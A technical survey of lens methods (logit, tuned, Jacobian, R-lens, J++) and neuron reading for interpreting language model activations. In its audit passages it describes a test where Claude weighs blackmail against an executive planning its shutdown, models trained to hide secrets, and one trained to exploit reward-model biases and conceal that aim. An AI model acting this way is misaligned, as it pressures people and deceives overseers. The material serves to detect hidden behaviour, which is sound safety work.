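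A rotation between two models' activation spaces can make one model's dictionary useless on the other, but it doesn't affect the logit lens, because each model's unembedding is rotated along with its activations. Only a change of coordinates between layers of the same model causes problems for the logit lens.

### Taking a reading

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested the logit lens on a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training text nor the prompt. While the copy with the secret word "smile" wrote hints, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of 42.

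The team therefore read layer 32 at every position in a response and averaged each token's probability across them. They discarded the tokens the model had written and took the highest-ranked of the rest as guesses. With a single response, the top guess was right 16.5% of the time, and the secret word was among the top five 35% of the time. With ten responses per copy, it was among the top five at least once for 75% of the copies.

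The best layer depends on the model and the concept. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks words that a prompt forbids through a 28-layer model and finds that their probability is close to zero up to layer 21. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) read layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B instead of layer 32 for models that hide what they have learned about the user's gender. It is safest to choose a layer by reading all of them on a few texts where the answer is known, and then keep to it, because someone who searches every layer for a meaningful word on a new text may well find one by chance.

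At the last layer, the logit lens reading must equal the model's own output, so comparing the two is a way to check the code. If they differ, the normalisation or the layer number is probably wrong. Because the last layer's reading adds nothing to what the output already shows, *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language model agents that yield to a majority, leaves that layer out of its analysis.

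When a question has a short answer, the natural position to read is the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Cywiński and colleagues read activations at the first-person pronouns in the user's message to find out what a model has inferred about the user. When the right position is unknown, averaging over a whole response favours tokens that are likely at many positions over those likely at only one. The text also has to make the model use the concept, because a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without retrieving it, in which case there may be nothing to read.

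### Comparing with a control

Many of the top tokens reflect the topic of the text or the format of the answer. Removing tokens that already occur in the prompt helps, but a stronger test is to compare the results with those from a control prompt that has the same form and length but lacks the concept of interest. Tokens that rank high for both prompts are not evidence of the concept.

When applying the logit lens to a fine-tuned model, researchers can use the original model as a control. Cywiński and colleagues gave logit-lens tokens to a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. Tokens from the fine-tuned models improved its guesses, while those from the original model generally didn't help and sometimes misled it.

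Another option is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's before decoding. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then averaged the differences at each position and decoded the averages. The decoded tokens often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. In these tests, the logit lens worked less well than Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into another prompt and has the model continue it.

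These successes may overstate how well the method works on ordinary models. All the models in that study had been fine-tuned on a narrow subject, and the traces mostly disappeared when the team mixed unrelated text into the training data. For this reason, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat data in their second study.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, ran a harder test on 61 small models. They trained the models to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines in military contexts. To estimate how many relevant tokens would appear by chance, they also scored each reading against a behaviour the model hadn't been trained to have. The logit lens often scored no higher than this chance level. It did better when they subtracted the original model's activations, but the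 results still varied widely between training methods, even when the behaviour was equally strong. Finding no relevant tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Access and cost

The logit lens requires the model's weights and one ordinary run of the model on the text. It can't be used on closed models, whose providers return text and at most some probabilities for the next token. Those probabilities come from the last layer, where the logit lens only reproduces the model's own output. Cywiński and colleagues note that even outside auditors who test models before release usually can't see activations. An open model can stand in for a closed one, but its activations are evidence about the closed model only to the extent that the two work alike.

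Each reading takes little compute, about 2.6 billion operations for activations of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. But for a model with 27 billion weights and 64 layers, reading every layer takes about three times as much compute as running the model. Reading only a few layers avoids most of this compute.

### Where readings go wrong

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, and in some models it fails in almost every layer. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. These are older models, but early layers are still a problem. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that at 16% of the depth of Minerva 7B, the logit lens showed nothing related to a question about the Mona Lisa, while the Jacobian lens, which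 corrects for changes between layers, already showed the names of painters. From 64% of the depth onwards, the two methods gave almost the same readings.

The lens can systematically favour some tokens even when the words it produces look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions at each layer of GPT-Neo 2.7B over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. The gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token's probability may therefore rise from one layer to the next because the lens's bias against it shrinks.

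The vocabulary also limits what a reading can express. Many names and most abstract ideas, such as "the user is testing me", have no token of their own. *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses a word's first token in such cases, which is ambiguous when several words share that token. *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of every important word in a name, takes the best rank, and removes tokens that two of the candidate names share. Looking up first tokens works for checking a concept already in mind, but is less helpful for discovering an unknown one, because the lens's list of tokens may show only a fragment.

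The unembedding is normally used to predict the next token, so the readings tend to reflect what comes next more than what the current word means. Cywiński and colleagues compared activations with the token embeddings instead, which may better show concepts active at the current position. However, on the models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, this sometimes produced words for both genders.

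Some information barely shows up in any list of tokens. Suppose activations have a third number to which the unembedding gives no weight. Then (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, 0) give the same reading, although later layers may process them very differently. Real unembeddings rarely give a direction zero weight, but the weight can be so small that the direction hardly affects the ranking.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) offers some evidence that the logit lens produces more false negatives than false positives. It compares the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps of written reasoning, testing whether each model had already reached its answer. The two methods agreed on about 75% of the steps. On nearly all the others, only Patchscopes found a match with the correct result. But agreement was no higher at the final layers, where the logit lens nearly reproduces the model's output,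 so some of the disagreement may be due to Patchscopes.

Even a correct reading doesn't prove that the model uses the information it shows. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, when the model went on to say the forbidden word, the word's probability kept rising through the last layers, but when the model followed the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. The curves show where the two cases diverge but not which components cause it. Testing for a cause requires changing the activation, for example by removing the word's direction, and checking whether the output changes.

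### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix the errors in early layers and the bias towards certain tokens. It converts the activation at each layer before applying the logit lens:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own affine map, made up of a matrix A and a list of offsets b. In the example with three tokens, suppose an early layer represents "Paris" by the direction (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The activation (0, 2) then gives a logit-lens reading of 87% for "Rome". If A swaps the two coordinates, the activation becomes (2, 0) and the reading is 87% for "Paris". The offsets correct for what the later layers add on average.

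The maps are trained to make each layer's reading match the model's final prediction, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total. For activations of 5,120 numbers, each layer's matrix has 26 million weights. An SAE with 81,920 latents, 16 for each of those numbers, has about 32 times as many weights. The maps for all layers can be trained in the same run, without labelled data.

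The tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens, and with much less bias, in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model's output depends on the directions that most affect the tuned lens's predictions. Removing these directions from the activations tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the output.

However, the tuned lens lacks part of the logit lens's main advantage because it needs training for each model, although a fine-tuned model can often use its parent's lens. When Belrose and colleagues applied maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, they found no significant difference on chat text compared with maps trained on Vicuna itself.

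The tuned lens's training goal also creates a problem that the logit lens doesn't have. If a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, a researcher who wants to follow the reasoning hopes to see "heart" in the middle layers, but training rewards the tuned lens for showing "four" as early as possible. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step on prompts with hidden steps like this.

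The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can explain closed ones, repeats an analysis with tuned lenses on 100 test prompts and finds no sign of a significant difference. The check was small and used one random seed and only some of the layers. It makes sense to start with the plain logit lens in the second half of a model and train a tuned lens only if the readings there are poor.

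### Entropy-Lens

A reading contains a probability for every token, which makes it awkward to compare many layers or models. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, reduce each reading to its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p log p

In the earlier example, the reading from (2, 1) has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the final output from (0, 3) has 0.30 bits. Three equally likely tokens would have 1.58 bits. The entropies at successive layers form a profile that shows where the model's prediction becomes more or less spread out across tokens. Computing this profile requires no additional training.

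Ali and colleagues compared entropy profiles across the layers of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. The profiles clustered by family, not by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell as the predictions narrowed. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. Within a family, the profiles lined up when layers were numbered by relative depth.

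The profiles also differed depending on whether a model had to continue a story, count its words or identify its main idea. A simple classifier that compared each profile with its nearest neighbours told the three tasks apart with an average score of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The researchers tested whether these changes matter by skipping selected layers while the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer where entropy rose most reduced accuracy to chance. In most of the Gemma models, too, skipping layers where entropy rose sharply lowered accuracy more than skipping layers where it fell sharply, but the chat version of Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite.

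A classifier can identify a model or task from its entropy profile even if the logit lens predicts the wrong words, because the pattern only has to be consistent. Interpreting the entropy as a count of the model's candidate words is riskier. For example, the low entropy in Llama's early layers could mean that the lens assigns high probability to the wrong words there. Differences between model families may partly reflect how well the lens fits each one.

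*TriLens* (2026) uses the same measure to detect hallucinations, but reads the attention output and the MLP output separately as well as the residual stream. This can reveal opposing contributions that cancel out in the stream. If attention adds (2, 0) and the MLP adds (−2, 0), the stream doesn't change, although one component pushes towards "Paris" and the other pushes away from it. According to *TriLens*, these separate readings show which tokens a component promotes, not what the model would predict from that component alone.

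### Labelling latents with the unembedding

Labelling an SAE latent by the words it promotes means applying the logit lens to its decoder direction instead of an activation. One first applies the final normalisation's learned per-coordinate scale, if it has one, then multiplies the unembedding by the direction and sorts the tokens by score. The softmax is unnecessary because only the order of the tokens matters.

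With the three tokens above, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gets scores of 0.6 for "Paris", 0.8 for "Rome" and −1.4 for "the". A latent with this direction promotes both city names, so "capital cities" would be a reasonable first label. For a layer with 81,920 latents, the multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly half a second on an H100. SAELens includes a tutorial on the technique.

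The same step works on directions found without an SAE. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a direction linked to noticing mistakes in a chain of reasoning. In Qwen3 4B and a 32B reasoning model, the direction's top tokens included "Nope", "Wait" and Chinese words for "but" and "but actually". Amplifying the direction made models detect more errors, which supports the link to noticing mistakes.

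An SAE can also reveal concepts that a logit-lens reading of the whole activation would hide. The activation (1, 6) contains some of the "Paris" direction, but the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability below 1% because "Rome" dominates. An SAE with one latent for each city would show both, with values of 1 and 6, and applying the unembedding to each latent separately could then identify its city.

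Token lists can be more useful than written descriptions when the concept is a single word. In experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, an auditing model guessed secrets more successfully from tokens than from text descriptions of SAE latents. The researchers attribute this to tokens being more direct evidence for such simple secrets, while descriptions tend to be broader and vary in quality.

A good latent in an early layer may still have a meaningless token list, because later layers have yet to transform its direction. A latent that detects something about the input, such as a position inside a quotation, may also not promote any recognisable group of words. Such latents need labels based on the passages that activate them. If a latent's token list and its activating passages both yield labels and the labels agree, the latent is a good candidate for steering.

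## The Jacobian lens: correcting for changes between layers

The logit lens reads an activation as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first transforms the activation using the average effect of those layers, then applies the same output step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, the J-lens produces a ranked list of tokens without a dictionary or labels, but it requires computing a matrix for each layer first.

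### From slopes to a matrix

A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Here the input is an activation at some layer and the output is the model's final activation. If both activations have d numbers, the table has d² entries.

In the previous section's vocabulary, the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". If the remaining layers swap the two numbers in every activation, raising the first number raises only the second number of the final activation, and raising the second raises only the first. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by the activation (2, 1) gives (1, 2). The logit lens gives 73% "Paris" for this activation, while the J-lens gives 73% "Rome", which matches the model's prediction.

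In a real model the slopes depend on the text, because the layers are not linear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at token t, and h_final(t′) is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand passages of 128 tokens, and the result is one matrix per layer. The reading of an activation h is then

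softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation as it is, this is the logit lens.

The lens is an approximation because it averages over contexts. If the layers swap the two numbers in three quarters of contexts and leave them unchanged in the rest, J has the rows (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). It turns (2, 1) into (1.25, 1.75), so the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 62% in every context, including those where the model is about to output "Paris".

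Including later tokens in the average matters a great deal. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves facts about Jordan as soon as it processes the name, but "basketball" is an unlikely next word until a few words later. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens that ignored later tokens did only slightly better than the logit lens.

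The J-lens also differs from the tuned lens in that it ignores constant additions. If the later layers add (0, 3) to every activation, the slopes don't change and J is the identity. The J-lens therefore still reads (2, 1) as "Paris", though the final activation is (2, 4) and the output is 88% "Rome". A tuned lens would learn the offset and show "Rome". Tuned lenses seem to learn such offsets in practice. In the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of its offsets, which are the same for every input.

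The two approaches are still closely related. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the final activation from the earlier one, apart from an offset. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this kind to explain why the J-lens works and analyses how far real, non-linear models deviate from that result.

### What fitting a lens costs

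Computing J takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and store the activations at every layer.
2. For each of the d numbers in the final activation, run one backward pass. This is the calculation that training uses to trace an output back to whatever influenced it, and it gives one row of J for every layer at once.
3. Average the results over the positions in the passage, and then over all passages.

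J has d² entries per layer, compared with about 32d² weights for an SAE 16 times as wide as the activation.

Computing the Jacobian lens for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B would take about 25 hours on one H100, or $100, on the same assumptions as the SAE estimates. A full set of SAEs would cost about $2,300. A backward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 5,120 passes (one for each number in an activation) over a thousand passages come to about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

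Far fewer passages may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on ten passages found hidden intermediate steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and more text improved it modestly. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for open models, used 25 for each. Using ten passages would cut the cost for Qwen3.5-27B to about a dollar. Neuronpedia also hosts J-lenses for several open models.

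As in SAE training, most teams leave out the first few tokens of each passage. Petrowitsch and colleagues skipped 16, and the ready-made lenses skip four. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings.

A lens is specific to the checkpoint it was fitted on, though perhaps not strictly. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public demo, hides lenses fitted on base models when the user wants a chat version, on the grounds that they would not be valid for a different model. Petrowitsch and colleagues nevertheless got useful results when they used the base model's lens to read the changes made by fine-tuning. Refitting takes little compute, so it is the safer choice.

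### Finding the steps between question and answer

The J-lens should be most useful where a model computes something it doesn't output. One prompt was about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, so the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". In Sonnet 4.5, the top J-lens token was "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards.

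Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and they measured how often each method ranked that word near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and for passages that hint at a concept, but large for multi-step arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and questions in other languages.

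This is good evidence that the J-lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the logit lens, but the logit lens is still a serious alternative. Gurnee and colleagues call it "quite useful in practice" and found that it captured much of the same content in later layers. Someone who needs only a rough reading from the second half of a model may not gain much from fitting J.

### Swapping one concept for another

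A token's J-lens vector is its row of W_U J, the direction that, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to output that token. In the example with swapped coordinates, the vector is (0, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "Rome", so the activation (2, 1) contains one unit of "Paris" and two of "Rome". Exchanging the amounts gives (1, 2), which the later layers turn into (2, 1), and the model outputs "Paris". In a real model, the exchange leaves everything in the activation outside those two directions unchanged.

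Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps to test whether models rely on the concepts in a reading. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-lens at middle layers. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

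The animal seems to be a real step in the calculation, because swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same layers. The review for Anthropic describes this evidence as convincing, although in its own reproduction with Qwen3.6 27B the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

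Success varied by subject. When the team exchanged one country for another in questions about facts such as capitals and languages, 42 of 48 swaps gave the right new answer. None of the 48 swaps involving relations between small numbers did. The model may not store small numbers along the J-lens vectors for number words, or it may compute these relations another way.

### J-space and what lies outside it

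There are far more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the activations that can be made by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory of how the brain shares information between processes. How useful J-space is for reading activations depends on how much of each activation it covers.

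In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but it seems to matter more than its size suggests. For a range of concepts, the team measured a direction from ordinary activations and split it into a J-space part, typically 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size.

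Models also use information that these swaps don't reach. In a test with a Spanish passage, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another task, the model had to break lines at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task, but it did show them when the model was asked how long the line was. As with the logit lens, a concept's absence from a reading is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

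SAE latents also show what the lens leaves out. Even at the layer with the most overlap, only about 15% of latents lined up with a few J-lens vectors, excluding those that merely promote the next token. Many of the others tracked details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Readings from audits

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and also "fake" and "fictional". After the team removed the directions for 28 words related to tests and fiction, the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180.

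This suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. But the review points out that removing a word's direction may also stop the model from writing the word, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will reason differently afterwards.

One of the team's tests is easier to interpret because the answer was already known. It used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the logit lens was applied to the model with it.

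Gurnee and colleagues also gave an automated auditor different tools for checking 18 statements about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The auditor did modestly better with the J-lens than with an SAE on four statements and worse on one. The answers used for scoring came from a third interpretability method, which could be wrong.

In a less favourable outside test, a commenter on the review used a J-lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. That lead was smaller than the commenter had required in advance. For now, the lens is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing whether a model is hiding something.

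### Single tokens and unreadable layers

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts relate.

To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that lead up to it and averaged the activations just before it would appear. The lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it takes a few hundred runs of the model per word and sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

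Readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the next token instead. In Sonnet 4.5 the useful range was about 38–92% of the depth, though the researchers couldn't make sense of some lists even there. For another model, two thirds of the depth is a sensible default. *U-Space* (2026) fixed that depth in advance for three models with 40 to 64 layers.

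### The failed replication on GPT-2

One independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. The code appears to have been correct, since setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and the computed slopes matched direct measurements. Fitting on 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference. Skipping the first 32 tokens improved the J-lens's rankings in early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens.

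The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model was about to predict, not whether the lens found intermediate steps. On the planet prompt, a lens passes if it shows the answer, "red", but fails if it shows the intermediate step, "Mars". The GPT-2 result agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues had reported for Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, also warns against treating J-lens readings as next-token predictions.

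A second test, closer to the lens's purpose, measured how much probability each lens gave to the words that followed over the next five positions. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave them several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did. This is evidence against any claim that the J-lens forecasts upcoming text. But a model can use "Mars" in its reasoning without writing it in the next five words, so the main claim remains untested on GPT-2.

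A fair test would use two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly and look for the unstated intermediate step, though such a small model may not answer enough of them. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues noted. The replication therefore doesn't refute the original results, but it is a reason to check a J-lens on small models before relying on it. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and don't know how the method depends on size.

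In the same experiments, keeping only the largest 1% of J's entries made the J-lens score best at seven of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine tokens came first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right prediction, so a lens can score well without extracting anything from the activation.

### The R-lens

Noise in early layers could mean that they contain no concepts a model could put into words, or that the lens fails to read them. In *R-lens*, Blank and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The effect of an early activation passes through many layers on its way to the output, and errors in the slopes build up along the way. The R-lens changes three rules in the backward pass and leaves everything else the same:

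- **Normalisation:** The lens treats the number that RMSNorm divides by as a constant. With ordinary slopes, doubling an activation has no effect after normalisation, so its own direction appears not to matter.
- **Activation functions:** In functions such as SiLU, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1, the lens treats the factor as a constant.
- **Products:** Where an MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on the activation, each gets half the credit. For example, x × x is 9 when x is 3. The ordinary slope is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18 counts the output twice. Halving the slope to 3 gives the correct total.

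Blank and colleagues compared the two lenses on five kinds of prompt similar to Anthropic's. The R-lens found the intermediate word more often in every model except the smallest of each of the two types. Its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens and by layer 14 with the J-lens. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

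The directions also affected the answers, so an early "Japan" probably reflects more than an association between two words. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens direction did in nearly every model. At least part of the noise in early layers therefore comes from the J-lens. Most of these concepts do appear in the J-lens in later layers, so the R-lens helps more with finding where a concept arises than with finding out whether it is present.

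### The J++ lens

The J-lens gives every position in the text equal weight, even though some contribute very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens in October to deal with this. It sorts the activations at each layer into groups of similar ones, computes an average Jacobian for each group and adds them up with learned weights. The published version for Qwen3.5 4B has eight groups:

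J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

In practice, the weights mostly remove the groups that give poor readings. The method also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no reason. It still produces a single matrix per layer, so it takes no more work to use than a J-lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, though they describe the update as preliminary.

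Unlike the J-lens, this method needs some labelled data, because fitting the weights requires questions with known intermediate steps. The questions can be general and don't have to relate to what the user wants to find.

Petrowitsch and colleagues independently tested the lenses on a different task. They trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5 4B, found the main directions in which training had changed the weights, and read those directions through the original model's lenses. With the J++ lens, a word naming the behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 cases, and the word ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The plain J-lens improved the typical ranking within single layers in ten cases, but it rarely improved the ranking over all layers combined because it promoted the same unrelated tokens at many layers. When they read differences in activations instead of weights,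 neither lens was consistently better than the logit lens.

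## Neurons and text-generating decoders as substitutes

Both lenses turn an activation into a list of single words. Other substitutes for a dictionary give fuller descriptions. Reading a model's neurons requires only the model itself, as does Patchscopes, which has the model describe its own activations. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences, but they require training another model to write them.

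### Neurons instead of latents

If researchers could interpret an MLP's neurons directly, they wouldn't need a dictionary for it. They turned to SAEs partly because most neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since changed position and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire, that neurons in modern models are mostly interpretable as they are.

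According to the essay, a neuron with several meanings usually starts with one meaning during training and spreads to related ones. It is rarely the arbitrary mixture that the superposition hypothesis would suggest. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each neuron has two "poles" because its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

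Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only a few of its many small MLPs on each token. They first tested whether its neurons are sparse. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, while replacing the activations of a single layer of Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope reconstruction raised that model's loss by 3.7%. That still leaves many neurons to read. In an MLP with 10,000 neurons, the remaining 7.8% would be 780 per token, compared with 20 to 200 active latents in a typical SAE.

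The team studied what each neuron does by tracing, in many contexts, which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the results into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and the team tested what another model could do with the description alone. The model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Its token-by-token estimates of strong activations were accurate enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron added 0.10 to the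 loss and at most 0.08 of that was recoverable, the estimates would recover about 0.058.

### Doubts about the neuron results

The 95% figure comes from an easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. For the Colorado neuron, even the broad label "US states" might pass. A harder test is whether neurons are easier to describe than arbitrary directions in the same space. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues, in which individual neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, and that comparison tests their claim more directly than the headline figures do.

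Their claim is also mainly about strong activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Weaker activations tend to occur on a wider range of inputs. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on the cut-off and on what counts as a single function.

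The choice of test text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail on these, and unexpected behaviour in unusual situations is one of the main reasons to interpret a model.

Earlier work from the research lab Transluce supports part of Goodfire's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and introduced a method for tracing computations through neurons. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the count of 780 active neurons, because only some of them need to matter for a particular output. Tracing through neurons also avoids the errors that transcoders introduce, because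 neurons are part of the model.

Comparing the interpretability of neurons and SAE latents is harder, partly because the usual SAE scores are unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some components frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on all the standard measures it used. A score that doesn't distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one can't show whether neurons are better or worse than either.

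Neurons are a promising alternative to an MLP dictionary or a transcoder, and a researcher can use them without training anything. But someone still has to produce descriptions of them for each model. They also cover only the MLPs, so they don't replace a dictionary for the residual stream.

### Patchscopes

With Patchscopes, a model puts its own activations into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a procedure with four steps:

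1. Run the model on the text of interest and save the activation at one token and layer.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for the information wanted and contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is".
3. Run the model on this prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the prompt and read what it writes.

The model can't see the original text in the last step, so anything specific to that text has to come from the saved activation.

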